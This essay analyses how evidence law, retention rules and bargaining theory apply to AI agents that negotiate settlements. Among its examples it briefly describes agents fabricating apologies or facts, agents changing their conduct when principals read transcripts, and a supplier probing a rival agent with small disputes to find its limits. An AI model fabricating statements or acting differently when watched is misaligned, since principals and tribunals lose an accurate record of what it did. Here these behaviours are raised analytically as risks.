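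The buyer could also argue that the message isn't hearsay. The hearsay rules define a statement as something a person asserts, and some judges have concluded that a machine's output therefore can't be hearsay. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, a tutorial on evidence from AI systems, lists United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado among the relevant cases. In that case, an appeals court admitted a satellite image on which Google Earth had automatically marked a set of coordinates. But a message from a language model isn't much like a map marker, because the model may be repeating what its principal told it or making something up.

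Monday's message probably reaches the tribunal by either route, but the route affects how the supplier can challenge it. If the message is the supplier's own admission, the buyer doesn't have to show that it is reliable, and the supplier has to explain it away. If it is machine output, the supplier can challenge the way the machine produced it. A proposed federal Rule 707, still unsettled when ComplexDiscovery wrote in August 2026, would help with that challenge by holding some machine-generated evidence to the reliability test for expert testimony.

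Contract law favours treating the message as the supplier's. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. The Act's official comments describe such a program as a tool of the person who uses it. This settles who is bound by a deal but doesn't directly settle a question of evidence. Still, it would be odd for a court to hold the supplier to a $35,000 settlement its agent signed while treating the messages that led to it as somebody else's.

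A small Canadian case supports the same conclusion. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him. Moffatt v. Air Canada doesn't bind American judges, and its chatbot was talking to a customer, not to another agent. But a supplier that made the same argument about its negotiating agent would probably lose too.

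Attribution also helps the supplier, because if Friday's offer is the supplier's, the supplier can seek to protect it. Rule 408 probably applies even though no person made the offer. An opponent might argue that the message is the supplier's for hearsay purposes but isn't a "statement" under Rule 408, since a program wrote it. But the definition that requires a person belongs to the hearsay rules and doesn't govern Rule 408, which also covers offers and conduct. Letting a program negotiate on one's behalf is surely conduct. Nobody has tested this in court, so a firm with a lot at stake would want a ruling before relying on it.

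### Messages that no human wrote or read

The wording of Rule 408 does not require a human author or reader. Any difficulty would come from the rule's purpose, which is to get people to talk openly, because an agent may write the same message regardless of the rule. The supplier would have to argue that protection still matters because it changes the instructions people give their agents.

Proving intent is a more practical problem. To decide whether talks were a genuine attempt to settle, a judge normally considers what the parties were trying to do. With an agent, the best evidence is its instructions. Suppose the supplier told its agent, "Settle this if you can, up to $45,000." That instruction shows the talks were settlement talks, but it also reveals the most the supplier would pay, which the buyer must not learn. A judge can read the instruction privately, but only if the supplier is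 willing to hand it over. If the instruction was "Find out what they really lost, and keep them busy until the deadline passes", relying on the rule would be risky for the supplier, because the instruction is evidence that the talks were not a genuine attempt to settle.

The supplier's agent might also apologize for a mistake that never happened. If it does so on Friday, Rule 408 should keep the apology from being used to prove fault. If it does so on Monday, the supplier has to persuade the tribunal that its own agent makes things up, which could make it harder to rely later on the same agent's record of when the truck left.

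### Chats between a person and a tool

Besides the messages that reach the counterparty, a negotiation by an AI agent can leave records of the principal's instructions, the agent's questions, and any drafts and plans that the operator's system keeps. Courts have started to rule on somewhat similar records in cases where a person consulted a chatbot, but none of those cases involved two agents negotiating.

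The best known is the criminal case against Bradley Heppner, an executive whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was the target of an investigation, Heppner used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. When the FBI arrested him, it seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Rakoff (2026) ruled in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* that the government could read them.

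Heppner had claimed attorney-client privilege and work-product protection. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Judge Rakoff found that Claude is not a lawyer and that the exchanges weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including in litigation. Heppner later sent the documents to his lawyers, but this didn't make them privileged. The work-product doctrine covers material that a party prepares for litigation. Rakoff reads it as protecting lawyers' thinking, and Heppner's lawyers admitted that they had not asked him to use Claude. If they had, Rakoff added, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent.

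Rakoff announced his decision in court on February 10, 2026. On the same day, a magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (Patti, 2026). Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer without a lawyer and had used ChatGPT to help with the case. The company demanded everything about her use of AI tools. Patti denied the request, partly because it came after the deadline, but also because the federal work-product rule covers what a party prepares, whether or not she has a lawyer. Patti also found that Warner had not given up this protection by typing her thoughts into ChatGPT, because that would require disclosure to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one, and AI programs "are tools, not persons".

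Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, a law firm's comparison of the two rulings, argues that they differ because of their facts, not the law. This is only partly convincing. The facts did differ, since Warner was in effect her own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers who hadn't directed him. But Rakoff also expressly disagreed with an earlier ruling that a party's own preparation can be work product without a lawyer's direction, and the Michigan decision rests on much the same view as that ruling. If a company has lawyers but its sales manager briefs an agent without their direction, a claim of work-product protection could succeed before one judge and fail before the other.

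A third court sided with Patti in March 2026. In Morgan v. V2X, another employment case with a self-represented plaintiff, a Colorado judge upheld the protection and distinguished Heppner, as Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* reports. According to Crowell & Moring's *Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026), the judge accepted that using AI technically discloses information to a third party but thought the information was very unlikely to reach an adversary. The plaintiff still had to name the AI tool.

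These rulings could protect the supplier's private instructions, but not Friday's offer. Patti and the Colorado judge found no waiver because a chatbot is not the opponent. The buyer's agent acts for the opponent, so everything the supplier's agent sends it has reached an adversary.

### The Krafton strategy

A Delaware lawsuit shows what private planning can look like in court. Krafton, a Korean games company, had bought the studio behind the game *Subnautica* and promised up to $250 million more, called an earnout, if sales were good enough. In May 2025, Krafton forecast that it would likely owe $191.8 million. Its chief executive, Changhan Kim, thought the company had already overpaid and feared looking like a "pushover".

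According to Vice Chancellor Lori Will's opinion, which the Delaware Courts published in March 2026, a colleague then warned Kim that firing the studio's leaders for cause would probably not cancel the earnout. Kim asked ChatGPT, which also replied that the payment would be difficult to cancel. At its suggestion, he set up a task force, "Project X", to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. Next, he had ChatGPT draft a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario". The draft recommended locking down the studio's publishing rights, keeping room for negotiation, and combining aggressive legal and financial pressure with softer incentives. Vice Chancellor Will quoted the plan at length and found that Krafton followed most of it over the next month.

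The court held that Krafton had breached the purchase agreement (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, 2026, *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*). The two sides settled that summer, with bonuses for the studio, according to *The Big Subnautica 2 Legal Drama Has Finally Been Settled* (Zwiezen, 2026).

The strategy was an internal Krafton plan, and Will used it as evidence of Krafton's aims. An agent's negotiating plan could be just as revealing. If the supplier's agent drafted a note that read "offer $35,000 now, stall if they refuse", the buyer would want it, and Rule 408 may not protect it, because the note was never part of the talks between the two sides. Romanek, in *Yes, Your CEO's AI Prompts May Be Discoverable (and Can Be Problematic)*, reads the opinion as setting no new standard for AI. That seems right, so companies should expect courts to treat such plans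 like any other internal document.

Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the chat about cancelling the earnout, although the plan ChatGPT wrote for him had included the advice to "log all communications". But a Slack message survived in which he complained to a colleague that ChatGPT was now answering that the earnout was difficult to cancel.

### An agent with access to the folder

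The latest ruling on an AI agent, dated December 2, 2026, concerns confidentiality rather than settlement. Airbnb is suing Alan Tillman over a trademark, and he had received confidential Airbnb files under a court order. Before submitting them to an AI tool, he had to meet safeguards that included certifying in writing that he could delete them from the tool afterwards. He kept the files on his hard drive and gave OpenAI's Codex, a desktop agent, access to the folder containing them. He argued that he had not uploaded anything.

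Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland found that giving the AI agent access to a folder counted as submitting the files in it (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). She barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material but refused to ban AI from the whole case.

The decision depends on the wording of one order, but it is still a useful warning for anyone who negotiates through an agent, because the files Airbnb had handed over included settlement agreements. A supplier that promises to keep a settlement confidential may break that promise by giving its agent access to the folder containing the settlement, even before the agent writes anything. Tillman also said that he couldn't certify what happened in his provider's retention and backup systems. Most principals can't either, so a principal that promises deletion to a counterparty may be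 promising something only its provider can do.

### What the firms must keep

The duty to preserve evidence begins when a party can reasonably anticipate litigation, which is roughly when Rule 408 begins to limit the use of settlement talks in court. From then on, firms have to keep their agents' messages, even inadmissible ones, because they may still be discoverable.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence it should have kept, and the evidence is lost as a result and can't be restored or replaced. If the loss hurts the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than needed to cure the harm. The judge may impose severe penalties, such as telling the jury to presume that the lost material was unfavourable or deciding the case against the party that lost it, only after finding that the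 party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

Suppose the supplier's system erases agent logs after 30 days and nobody switches this off when the $55,000 demand arrives. The messages between the agents are probably safe, since the buyer's agent has a copy of every one and the rule doesn't cover a loss that the parties can repair from another copy. But the supplier's instructions to its agent may exist nowhere else. The main risk of automatic deletion is therefore the loss of the supplier's private records, which a court may need to decide whether its agent was really trying to settle.

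A firm doesn't always control how long data is kept. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, ComplexDiscovery notes, a court imposed a broad order to preserve data going forward, which was later replaced by a narrower, negotiated arrangement. A lawsuit between a newspaper and an AI company can therefore affect how long the chats of people outside the case are kept.

*DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) describes a memorandum that Attorney General Todd Blanche issued on December 3, 2026. It directs federal prosecutors to ask whether a company's records reliably show what people told an AI system and what the system did. Prosecutors are also to examine the choice to use zero data retention, which means the model's provider doesn't store prompts and outputs. The memorandum doesn't create a new legal duty or require a particular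 method of record-keeping. But a company that uses zero retention to keep its settlement talks private now has a reason to document why, and to keep some other record of what its agent did.

Private litigants can demand prompts too. In one case, an expert's team used AI prompts to choose which documents she reviewed, and a federal judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions and so subject to disclosure. The team had kept no complete record of them, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). The same problem could arise in the parts dispute if the buyer hires an expert to calculate its loss and her team uses an AI agent to sort the invoices.

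Even a log described as complete contains only what its designers chose to record. A sample essay in the ComplexDiscovery tutorial lists some of their choices, such as whether the system records every request or one in a hundred, whether it stores a prompt or only a code computed from it, and whether it notes which version of the model answered. The essay calls such a log the first draft of its operator's defence, but the tutorial's examiner says this goes too far, because engineers mostly make these choices for reasons of cost and debugging. The gaps could still matter a great deal in a settlement dispute. If a log kept the sentence "the delay was our fault" but not the hypothetical question that prompted it, the answer would look like a confession.

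### European logging duties

People who say that AI systems must keep logs most often have the European Union's AI Act in mind. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep those logs. Article 26(6) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to keep them too, for a period suited to the system's purpose and at least six months.

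None of these duties applies yet. According to ComplexDiscovery, an amending regulation in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, they won't cover many ordinary negotiating agents, since uses such as bargaining over machine parts aren't on the list. The list does include AI that assists judges and AI used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, so an automated arbitrator could face the duty to record events while the agents arguing before it did not. The Act also doesn't plainly require that record to be a word-for-word transcript of every negotiation.

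ISO/IEC 24970, a technical standard on how AI systems should log, entered its final ballot on August 28, 2026. A company could follow it voluntarily. So for now, a European firm that keeps every message its agent sends usually does so by choice, or because of a contract, a lawsuit or some other law.

### A dispute protocol with no offers in it

Some developers want a permanent log to be part of the dispute process. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026) sets out an Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol for transactions between AI agents. It is an individual draft from one vendor, SwarmSync.AI, circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. The task force has not adopted the draft, which expires in March 2027. It is still worth examining because it is detailed enough to show where settlement talk would or wouldn't fit.

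The draft defines six types of message. An agent can send a flag to alert its principal that something looks wrong. Only the principal can file a dispute, for a fee. Either side can then submit evidence. A registry assigns the arbitrators, who sign a ruling, and a final message directs the payment system to release, refund or split the money. Each entry carries a code computed from the previous entry, which makes the record a permanent log.

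None of the six is a settlement offer. The draft has a state called "SETTLED", but it means the payment system has carried out the ruling. A case can end without a ruling if the filer withdraws or a deadline passes.

The protocol has no message for proposing a refund, and Stone's own example shows how one could leave both sides better off. A small business sends an agent to book a $250 hotel room in Portland without naming the state, and the agent books one in Maine when the business wanted Oregon. The business pays $25 to file a dispute. The panel finds the instructions ambiguous and refunds $175, and the business gets half of its filing fee back. It ends up with $162.50, and the hotel's side keeps $75. If the hotel's agent had offered a $170 refund at the start, the business would have been $7.50 better off and the hotel $5 better off. Any refund between $162.50 and $175 would have been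 better for both than the ruling.

The agents could bargain somewhere else while the case is open. Stone gives them a small reason to settle early, since a filer who withdraws before the evidence stage gets 75% of the fee back, compared with 25% after that. But only an arbitrator's ruling can split the money the system holds, so the parties would have to arrange an agreed split outside the system.

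The flags are riskier than they look. In the hotel example, the agent that booked the wrong city signs a message reporting the mismatch before anyone has filed a dispute. If the principal does nothing, the flag expires and can no longer support a filing, but it stays in the audit log. In the parts dispute, a flag from the supplier's agent on Monday would be a signed, permanent and unprotected statement that the delivery had gone wrong. A supplier that understood this might well tell its agent never to flag anything, and would then learn about problems later than it could have.

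The process would also help later adversaries learn from earlier cases. The system indexes every ruling by type of contract, and arbitrators in later cases must cite similar rulings or explain why they differ. This is good for consistency, but a supplier with a recurring booking problem would build up a searchable history of it, and so would have a strong reason to settle early and quietly through another channel.

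Rule 408 would not automatically apply in arbitration. It binds federal courts, but arbitrators usually follow the rules the parties agreed to. Under the draft, each principal signs its arbitration terms when it first deploys its agent, before any dispute arises. If the supplier's agent offered $35,000 by ordinary message on Friday and the talks failed, the buyer could submit that offer to the panel as evidence, and nothing in the draft would require the panel to disregard it.

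## How a readable record changes offers in theory

The argument for protected channels depends on the premise that parties concede less when a tribunal can read what they wrote. Lawyers believe this from experience, but they can't easily tell the effect of the record apart from everything else that makes people stubborn. In *Keeping Society in the Dark*, the economists Daughety and Reinganum (1995) isolated that effect in a mathematical model and found that letting a judge see a settlement demand leads to more trials. The mechanism differs a little from the one lawyers describe, because the parties in the model don't stop talking.

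### One demand, two readers

The model fits the dispute over late parts quite closely if the firms disagree only about the amount. As before, only the buyer knows its loss, L, and a hearing costs each side $10,000. Suppose every loss between $20,000 and $60,000 is equally likely. The buyer's agent makes one demand, and the supplier's agent either accepts it or refuses and goes to a hearing.

So far, the tribunal in this example has always measured L exactly. In the model, the hearing fails to reveal the loss with probability e, and the judge then awards the best estimate that the permitted evidence supports. The judge knows only that the talks failed, unless the rules admit settlement talk, in which case the judge also knows what the buyer demanded.

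The buyer wants to ask for as much as the supplier would pay to avoid a hearing, which is roughly L plus $10,000. But a supplier that accepted every such demand would get demands for $70,000 from buyers who had lost $20,000. It therefore has to refuse some demands, and refuse high ones more often than low ones. In the model's equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the risk of refusal rises just fast enough that buyers gain nothing by exaggerating, so the supplier can infer each buyer's true loss from its demand.

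Suppose the supplier refuses a certain demand 60% of the time, and the buyer considers asking for $1,000 more. If the judge will never see the demand, the extra $1,000 pays off only in the 40% of cases where the supplier accepts, so it is worth $400 on average. A refusal costs the buyer $20,000, because the buyer gets the hearing's award minus $10,000 instead of that award plus $10,000. The $400 gain is canceled out if the supplier refuses the higher demand 2 percentage points more often.

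If the judge can read the demand, exaggerating it can also pay after a refusal, because a judge who can't measure the loss will rely on the demand. With e at 0.1, this adds 60% of 10% of $1,000, or $60. The supplier's refusal rate must now be 2.3 percentage points higher to make the exaggeration worthless.

These small differences add up as demands rise. If the rules bar settlement talk, a buyer with loss L ends up at a hearing with probability

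1 − exp[−(1 − e)(L − 20,000) / 20,000]

where L − 20,000 is the amount by which the loss exceeds the smallest possible one, and the 20,000 under the line is the two sides' combined hearing costs. If demands are admissible, the probability is that figure divided by 1 − e, at least while e is small.

In Daughety and Reinganum's model, the extra hearings happen even though the judge knows, as an experienced judge would, that demands are inflated and works out the true loss from them. The supplier still has to refuse some demands, because those refusals deter claimants from overstating their losses.

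### The parts dispute in numbers

When e is 0.1, a buyer that lost $40,000 goes to a hearing about 59% of the time if the judge can't see its demand, and 66% of the time if the judge can. Averaged over all possible losses, the rates are 54% and 60%. Six more hearings per hundred disputes, at $20,000 each, cost the two firms together about $1,200 per dispute.

These rates are far too high to describe real litigation, in which few cases reach trial. They are high because the parties are limited to a single take-it-or-leave-it demand and face a lot of uncertainty relative to the cost of a hearing. The difference between the rates under the two rules is more informative than either rate alone.

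A readable record makes exaggeration more tempting for every buyer, but it doesn't raise every demand. Demands run from about $32,500 to $68,500 if the judge can't see them, and from $30,000 to $70,000 if the judge can. A buyer that lost $40,000 asks for $50,000 when its demand is admissible, slightly less than the $50,500 or so it asks for otherwise. Without the demand, a judge who can't measure the loss awards every buyer the same amount, about $44,900, which is above the average loss of $40,000 because buyers with large losses reach a hearing more often. That flat award helps buyers with small losses and hurts those with large ones, and both sides take it into account when they bargain. As a result, only buyers that lost more than about $44,900 ask for more when the judge can read the demand.

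Premise 1 therefore needs careful wording. In this model, a readable record deters settlement mainly by making the supplier less willing to accept an offer.

### Playing to the judge

Honest bargaining starts to break down when the hearing is less reliable. With the costs and losses of the parts dispute, this happens once e passes about 0.2, where the supplier would have to refuse the highest demands every time. A buyer that is certain to be refused has no reason to ask for a realistic sum, so it makes an extravagant demand to impress the judge instead. Daughety and Reinganum call this "playing to the judge".

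With e at 0.3, buyers that lost more than about $49,600 make extravagant demands. For a buyer exactly at that threshold, an honest demand of $59,600 would fail 92% of the time, and giving up the other 8% chance of settling costs about $1,600 on average. But an extravagant demand puts the buyer in a group with losses between $49,600 and $60,000. An uninformed judge can't tell these buyers apart and awards each of them $54,800. That is $5,200 more than this buyer lost, and a 30% chance of it is also worth about $1,600. Buyers with larger losses gain less from the judge's guess, but the supplier would refuse their honest demands too, so they give up little by making extravagant ones.

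The model gives these results for the parts dispute:

| Chance that the hearing doesn't reveal the loss (e) | Disputes reaching a hearing if the judge can't see the demand | Disputes reaching a hearing if the judge can | Buyers who play to the judge when demands are admissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 57% | none |
| 0.1 | 54% | 60% | none |
| 0.3 | 46% | 66% | those that lost more than $49,600 |
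| 0.5 | 37% | 73% | those that lost more than $38,000 |

When hearings cost less, the problem starts at a lower value of e. If a hearing cost each side $5,000 and nothing else changed, some buyers would choose their demands to influence the judge once e passed about 0.02. Above 0.5, all of them would, and every dispute would go to a hearing. This matters for automated panels, whose main attraction is their low cost. Each unnecessary hearing would waste less money, but there could be many more of them if the panel could read the agents' demands and sometimes couldn't establish the facts.

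### Who gains from the shield

Barring settlement talk as evidence saves money overall, but it leaves the supplier worse off. With e at 0.1, making demands admissible saves the supplier about $490 per dispute on average and costs the buyer about $1,680. The supplier gains because the judge no longer awards an inflated $44,900 when the evidence is insufficient. In this example, even the buyer with the largest possible loss does slightly worse when demands are admissible, although Daughety and Reinganum note that with other numbers some claimants with large losses would prefer admissibility.

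They conclude that consumers injured by products should want settlement talk kept out of court, while the corporations that made the products should want it let in. This may surprise people who think secrecy mainly helps big defendants. It also suggests that a firm equally likely to be the buyer or the supplier in its next dispute would gain from a contractual shield, while a firm that only sells could reasonably decline one.

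Admissibility can also make awards more accurate. While e is low, a judge who reads the demand always learns the true loss, either from the hearing or from the demand. A judge who can't read it will sometimes award $44,900 to a buyer that lost $60,000. This advantage shrinks once buyers start inflating their demands to influence the judge, and disappears if all of them do, because the judge can't infer a buyer's loss from identical demands.

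In the top row of the table, the hearing always reveals the loss, so the judge never needs the demand and the rule makes no difference. This is the most awkward result for supporters of protected channels. Machines and software record many events well. If the buyer's factory system shows exactly which production lines stopped and for how long, e may be close to zero, and shielding the agents' talk would make little difference with this judge.

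In that case the firms could do better still by sharing the records during the talks. The supplier refuses demands because it can't check them. If the buyer's agent could prove a loss of $40,000 at the start, the two agents could settle between $30,000 and $50,000, and the supplier wouldn't need to refuse demands strategically. Better records don't have this effect if only the judge sees them. In the table, a lower e means slightly more hearings when the rules bar settlement talk, because it ties the buyer's expected award more closely to its true loss, which gives the buyer more to exaggerate.

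But evidence of events can be incomplete or unreliable. The factory system may show a stoppage without showing whether the late parts caused it, and an agent's own account may include things it made up. The argument for shielding talk is stronger when the facts are hard to establish some other way.

### When the supplier makes the offer

A supplier worried about its $35,000 offer is in a different position from a buyer worried about its demand. *Revelation and Suppression of Private Information in Settlement-Bargaining Models* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2014), a survey, describes the other standard version, in which the uninformed side, here the supplier, makes the offer. The buyer accepts any offer above its loss minus $10,000.

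With the same figures and a reliable tribunal, the supplier does best by offering $30,000. The half of buyers that lost less than $40,000 accept, and the other half go to a hearing. If the supplier trims its offer to $25,000 because it fears that a later reader will treat the offer as an admission, only buyers that lost less than $35,000 accept, and the share of disputes reaching a hearing rises to about 63%.

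The trim costs the supplier only about $300 per dispute and the buyer about $2,200. The supplier loses little because paying less to the buyers who accept almost makes up for the extra hearings, so even a small worry about the record is enough to make it hold back. This is closer to what lawyers mean when they say that records deter concessions.

It is harder to say what a sensible judge would learn from the supplier's offer. The offer can't reveal the buyer's loss, which the supplier doesn't know. But the supplier may know more than anybody else about its own fault. The 2014 survey describes a model of antitrust cases in which the defendant knows whether it is guilty. In that model, innocent defendants never offer to settle with the government, so any offer reveals guilt and brings private lawsuits. Some guilty defendants make an offer anyway, and settle the private lawsuits too.

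### How much the model leaves out

The model allows only one demand, while real agents can exchange hundreds of messages. Daughety and Reinganum defend this choice by noting that a trial date acts as a deadline, so somebody has to make the last offer before it. In earlier work, they let both sides choose when to make proposals and got the same outcome as with a single offer. That result eases the concern about timing, but the model still leaves out admissions, apologies and explanations, which make up a large part of what Rule 408 protects.

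Talks can fail for reasons other than a hidden loss. *Pretrial negotiations under optimism* (Vasserman and Yildiz, 2019) models two sides who are both too optimistic about what the judge will decide, and who settle as soon as public information about the case arrives. Two agents whose principals are both overconfident may need shared evidence more than a private channel.

Some claimants have more than one kind of private information. *Private Information in Two Dimensions* adds a second kind to the usual model, in an analysis of malicious plaintiffs, and finds that this may increase the settlement rate and leave the uninformed side better off. This does not reverse the result about admissibility, but it is a reason not to treat the 54% and 60% figures as forecasts.

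### Later claimants

If the supplier's booking system keeps failing, it may have more to fear from later claimants than from the judge in the first dispute. In *Informational externalities in settlement bargaining* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2002), two claimants harmed by the same defendant sue one after the other. The defendant knows how likely a court is to hold it liable, and the later claimant tries to infer this from how the earlier case ended.

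The later claimant is most likely to find out about the defendant after a trial, less likely after an open settlement, and least likely after a confidential one. The defendant will therefore pay extra for confidentiality, which lets the earlier claimant ask for more. In the model, confidentiality also widens the range of defendants who settle the earlier case.

So confidentiality produces settlements here, partly by keeping the next customer from learning that it has a claim. The supplier and the first buyer split the benefit, and the next customer bears the loss. A 2014 survey by the same authors reports their finding that firms choose to make less safe products when settlements about product safety are confidential. Settlement rates alone are therefore a poor measure of whether a shield does any good.

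### A principal who reads every line

Principals have good reason to check their agents' work, but agents may work differently when checked. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, examines when seeing more of an expert's work makes an employer worse off. The answer depends on whether the employer sees the expert's actions or only the results.

Prat's main example is abstract, but it applies to bargaining. Suppose a negotiator must either hold firm or concede, and each is the right choice half the time. Half of all negotiators are skilled. A skilled negotiator always recognises cases where holding firm is right but has to guess in cases where conceding is right. An unskilled one always guesses. Negotiators don't know which kind they are, and they want the principal to think they are skilled.

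If the principal sees only whether the decision turned out well, the negotiator's best strategy is to follow its own judgement, and it makes the right choice five times in eight.

Now the principal can see the decision as well. If the negotiator still followed its judgement, a principal who saw it hold firm correctly would put the chance that it is skilled at two-thirds. Holding firm wrongly or conceding correctly would leave the chance at one-half. Conceding wrongly would prove the negotiator unskilled, because a skilled one never makes that mistake. Holding firm therefore never looks worse than conceding, whatever happens later, and looks better whenever it was the right choice, so the negotiator holds firm every time. It is now right only half the time, and the principal learns nothing about its skill, because skilled and unskilled negotiators behave identically.

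This result depends on skill showing up mainly in one kind of decision. If skilled negotiators could also recognise, at least three-quarters of the time, when to concede, the problem would go away, and seeing the decisions would only help the principal. In the model, negotiators do whatever looks clever, which need not be tough. If principals think good negotiators are the ones who close deals, a watched negotiator may concede too much.

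Other models do predict that negotiators bargain harder when they are watched. In Fingleton and Raith (2005), a buyer and a seller each bargain through an agent who wants to look skilled. Skilled agents can learn something about the other side's limit, and unskilled agents try to imitate them. When principals can watch the whole negotiation, unskilled agents bargain more aggressively, which makes delay or disagreement more likely. The working-paper version, *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, concludes that private bargaining is more efficient. Stasavage (2004), in *Open-door or closed-door?*, argues that making international negotiations public helps citizens hold their representatives to account but also gives those representatives a reason to take aggressive positions to prove their loyalty.

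An audience can help a negotiator, though. In Perry and Samuelson's *Open- versus Closed-Door Negotiations* (1994), the people a negotiator represents can end the talks after the other side rejects an offer. This threat makes the other side less likely to reject offers. The buyer's agent might likewise get a better deal if the supplier knows that the buyer's impatient management is reading the messages.

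Private talks can also hurt people who are excluded from them. In a model of diplomacy by Malis and Smith (2021), secrecy lets a leader trade a concession for a visit from a foreign power, which always benefits the foreign power. In a laboratory experiment by Agranov and Tergiman (*Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*), people competing for favours from those in power made back-room deals when they could talk privately. Requiring all communication to be public made the outcomes more equal. A dispute between two firms usually involves less competition of this kind, but one with several creditors or injured customers could involve a lot of it.

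Prat's results suggest a compromise in which the principal reads the transcript only after the dispute is over. Seeing a negotiator's actions does the most harm when the principal can't yet see how they turned out, because fear of visible failure keeps a negotiator honest. Prat mentions a similar practice in Sweden, which has a strong freedom-of-information law but releases the working papers behind a public decision only after the government has carried it out.

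For settlements, however, waiting may not be enough. If the buyer's agent accepts $45,000, nobody finds out what the tribunal would have awarded, so the principal may never know whether conceding was a mistake. It is also hard for the principal to promise not to read the transcript, because reading it after the negotiation always reveals something useful. An agent that expects the principal to read it will bargain with that in mind.

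Another reason for secrecy is that information revealed to a principal may also reach a third party. Prat sets this reason aside, but it matters at least as much here. If the buyer keeps a transcript to supervise its agent, somebody else may later demand it.

### A counterparty that remembers

In Daughety and Reinganum's model, the supplier can work out the buyer's exact loss from the buyer's demand, whether or not the judge can read that demand. This does no harm in a single dispute, because the buyer is already demanding the most the supplier will pay. But it may hurt the buyer if the firms deal with each other every month, because once the supplier knows what a day's delay costs the buyer, it can use that figure in the next dispute or price negotiation.

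Suppose the buyer's agent accepts $5,000 less than it could have got, because its principal badly wants to avoid a $10,000 hearing. This makes sense if the dispute is a one-off. But if the supplier remembers and offers $5,000 less in each of the next two disputes, which would have settled anyway, the buyer has given up $15,000 to save $10,000. A buyer that expects this will be more stubborn in the first dispute.

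People who bargain repeatedly know this problem well, but agents could make it worse. The supplier's system can store the exact sentence in which the buyer's agent conceded and retrieve it a year later. If the buyer uses the same model with the same instructions in every dispute, its limit in one may be a good guide to its limit in the others. The supplier might even test the agent with small disputes to find out where it gives in. Making the talks inadmissible doesn't stop the supplier from using them in these ways.

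### How principals may respond

A principal that worries about these readers has three fairly obvious ways to protect itself, and all of them cost something.

A supplier might forbid concessions by telling its agent never to admit fault and never to offer more than $20,000 without approval. In the parts dispute, only buyers that lost less than $30,000 would accept $20,000, so three-quarters of disputes would have to go to a person for approval or to a hearing. The ban on admissions does less visible harm, because the agent can't explain that a booking error caused the delay. That explanation might have reassured the buyer that its next order was safe.

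The supplier can keep fewer records, at least until a lawsuit is likely. But the buyer still has its copy of the messages, so the supplier may lose the context of an admission while the admission itself survives. Careless deletion may also remove delivery and booking records along with the chat. That makes the facts harder to establish, and a judge would rely most on what the agents wrote when the facts are hard to establish. If such deletion raised e from 0.1 to 0.3, the share of disputes reaching a hearing would rise from 60% to 66% with admissible demands.

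The third option is the telephone. Two managers can settle the matter in a call and have their agents write up the agreed terms. This may work very well for a $40,000 dispute, but it makes no sense for a $250 hotel booking, because an hour of two people's time could cost more than the booking. A voice agent doesn't help much if its operator keeps a transcript. The telephone already works as an informal protected channel, but mainly for disputes large enough to justify people's time. It also gives up most of the speed and low cost that made agents attractive, and leaves the principal without a reliable account of what its manager said.

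The benefit of a protected channel depends on which of these it replaces. If the managers would have settled by phone anyway, the channel saves them an hour. But if the supplier would otherwise have capped its agent at $20,000, the channel could help settle disputes that now end in a hearing.

### Can software be deterred?

If an AI agent makes the same offer whoever is reading, rules designed for nervous people may be pointless for software.

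In the models, however, this behavior comes from incentives rather than nerves. The buyer in Daughety and Reinganum's model exaggerates because it gains by doing so, and the supplier refuses demands because it would otherwise overpay. An agent told to get the best result for its principal would have the same reasons to behave this way, provided it knew who could read its messages and could work out the strategic consequences.

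These incentives affect an agent most directly through its instructions. An agent told never to admit fault can comply without understanding why. A principal that didn't give this instruction at first would probably add it after its first bad experience.

Training is a less certain route. If a developer rewarded an agent for the final outcome of disputes, including those that went to a tribunal, the agent would learn to avoid whatever tribunals later used against it. But scoring only the price of completed deals would teach it nothing about tribunals. Agents also learn from human writing, which includes many cautious letters from lawyers. An agent might imitate that caution even where talks are fully protected, and the protection would then change nothing until someone told the agent about it.

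Prat's argument also applies to AI agents, with a similar adjustment. An agent has no career, but its principal can replace it with a rival vendor's model, so its own vendor has a reason to make it look skilled to customers who read transcripts. The sales manager who supervises the agent does have a career, and may prefer instructions that will look tough to the boss.

In one respect, software might avoid this problem better than people can. The supplier refuses high demands because it can't tell an honest buyer from an exaggerating one. If the buyer could prove that its agent was running a program that always reports the true loss, the supplier could accept a high demand without fear of encouraging exaggeration. An ordinary agent's word isn't enough, because its principal may have told it to exaggerate or given it a false figure.

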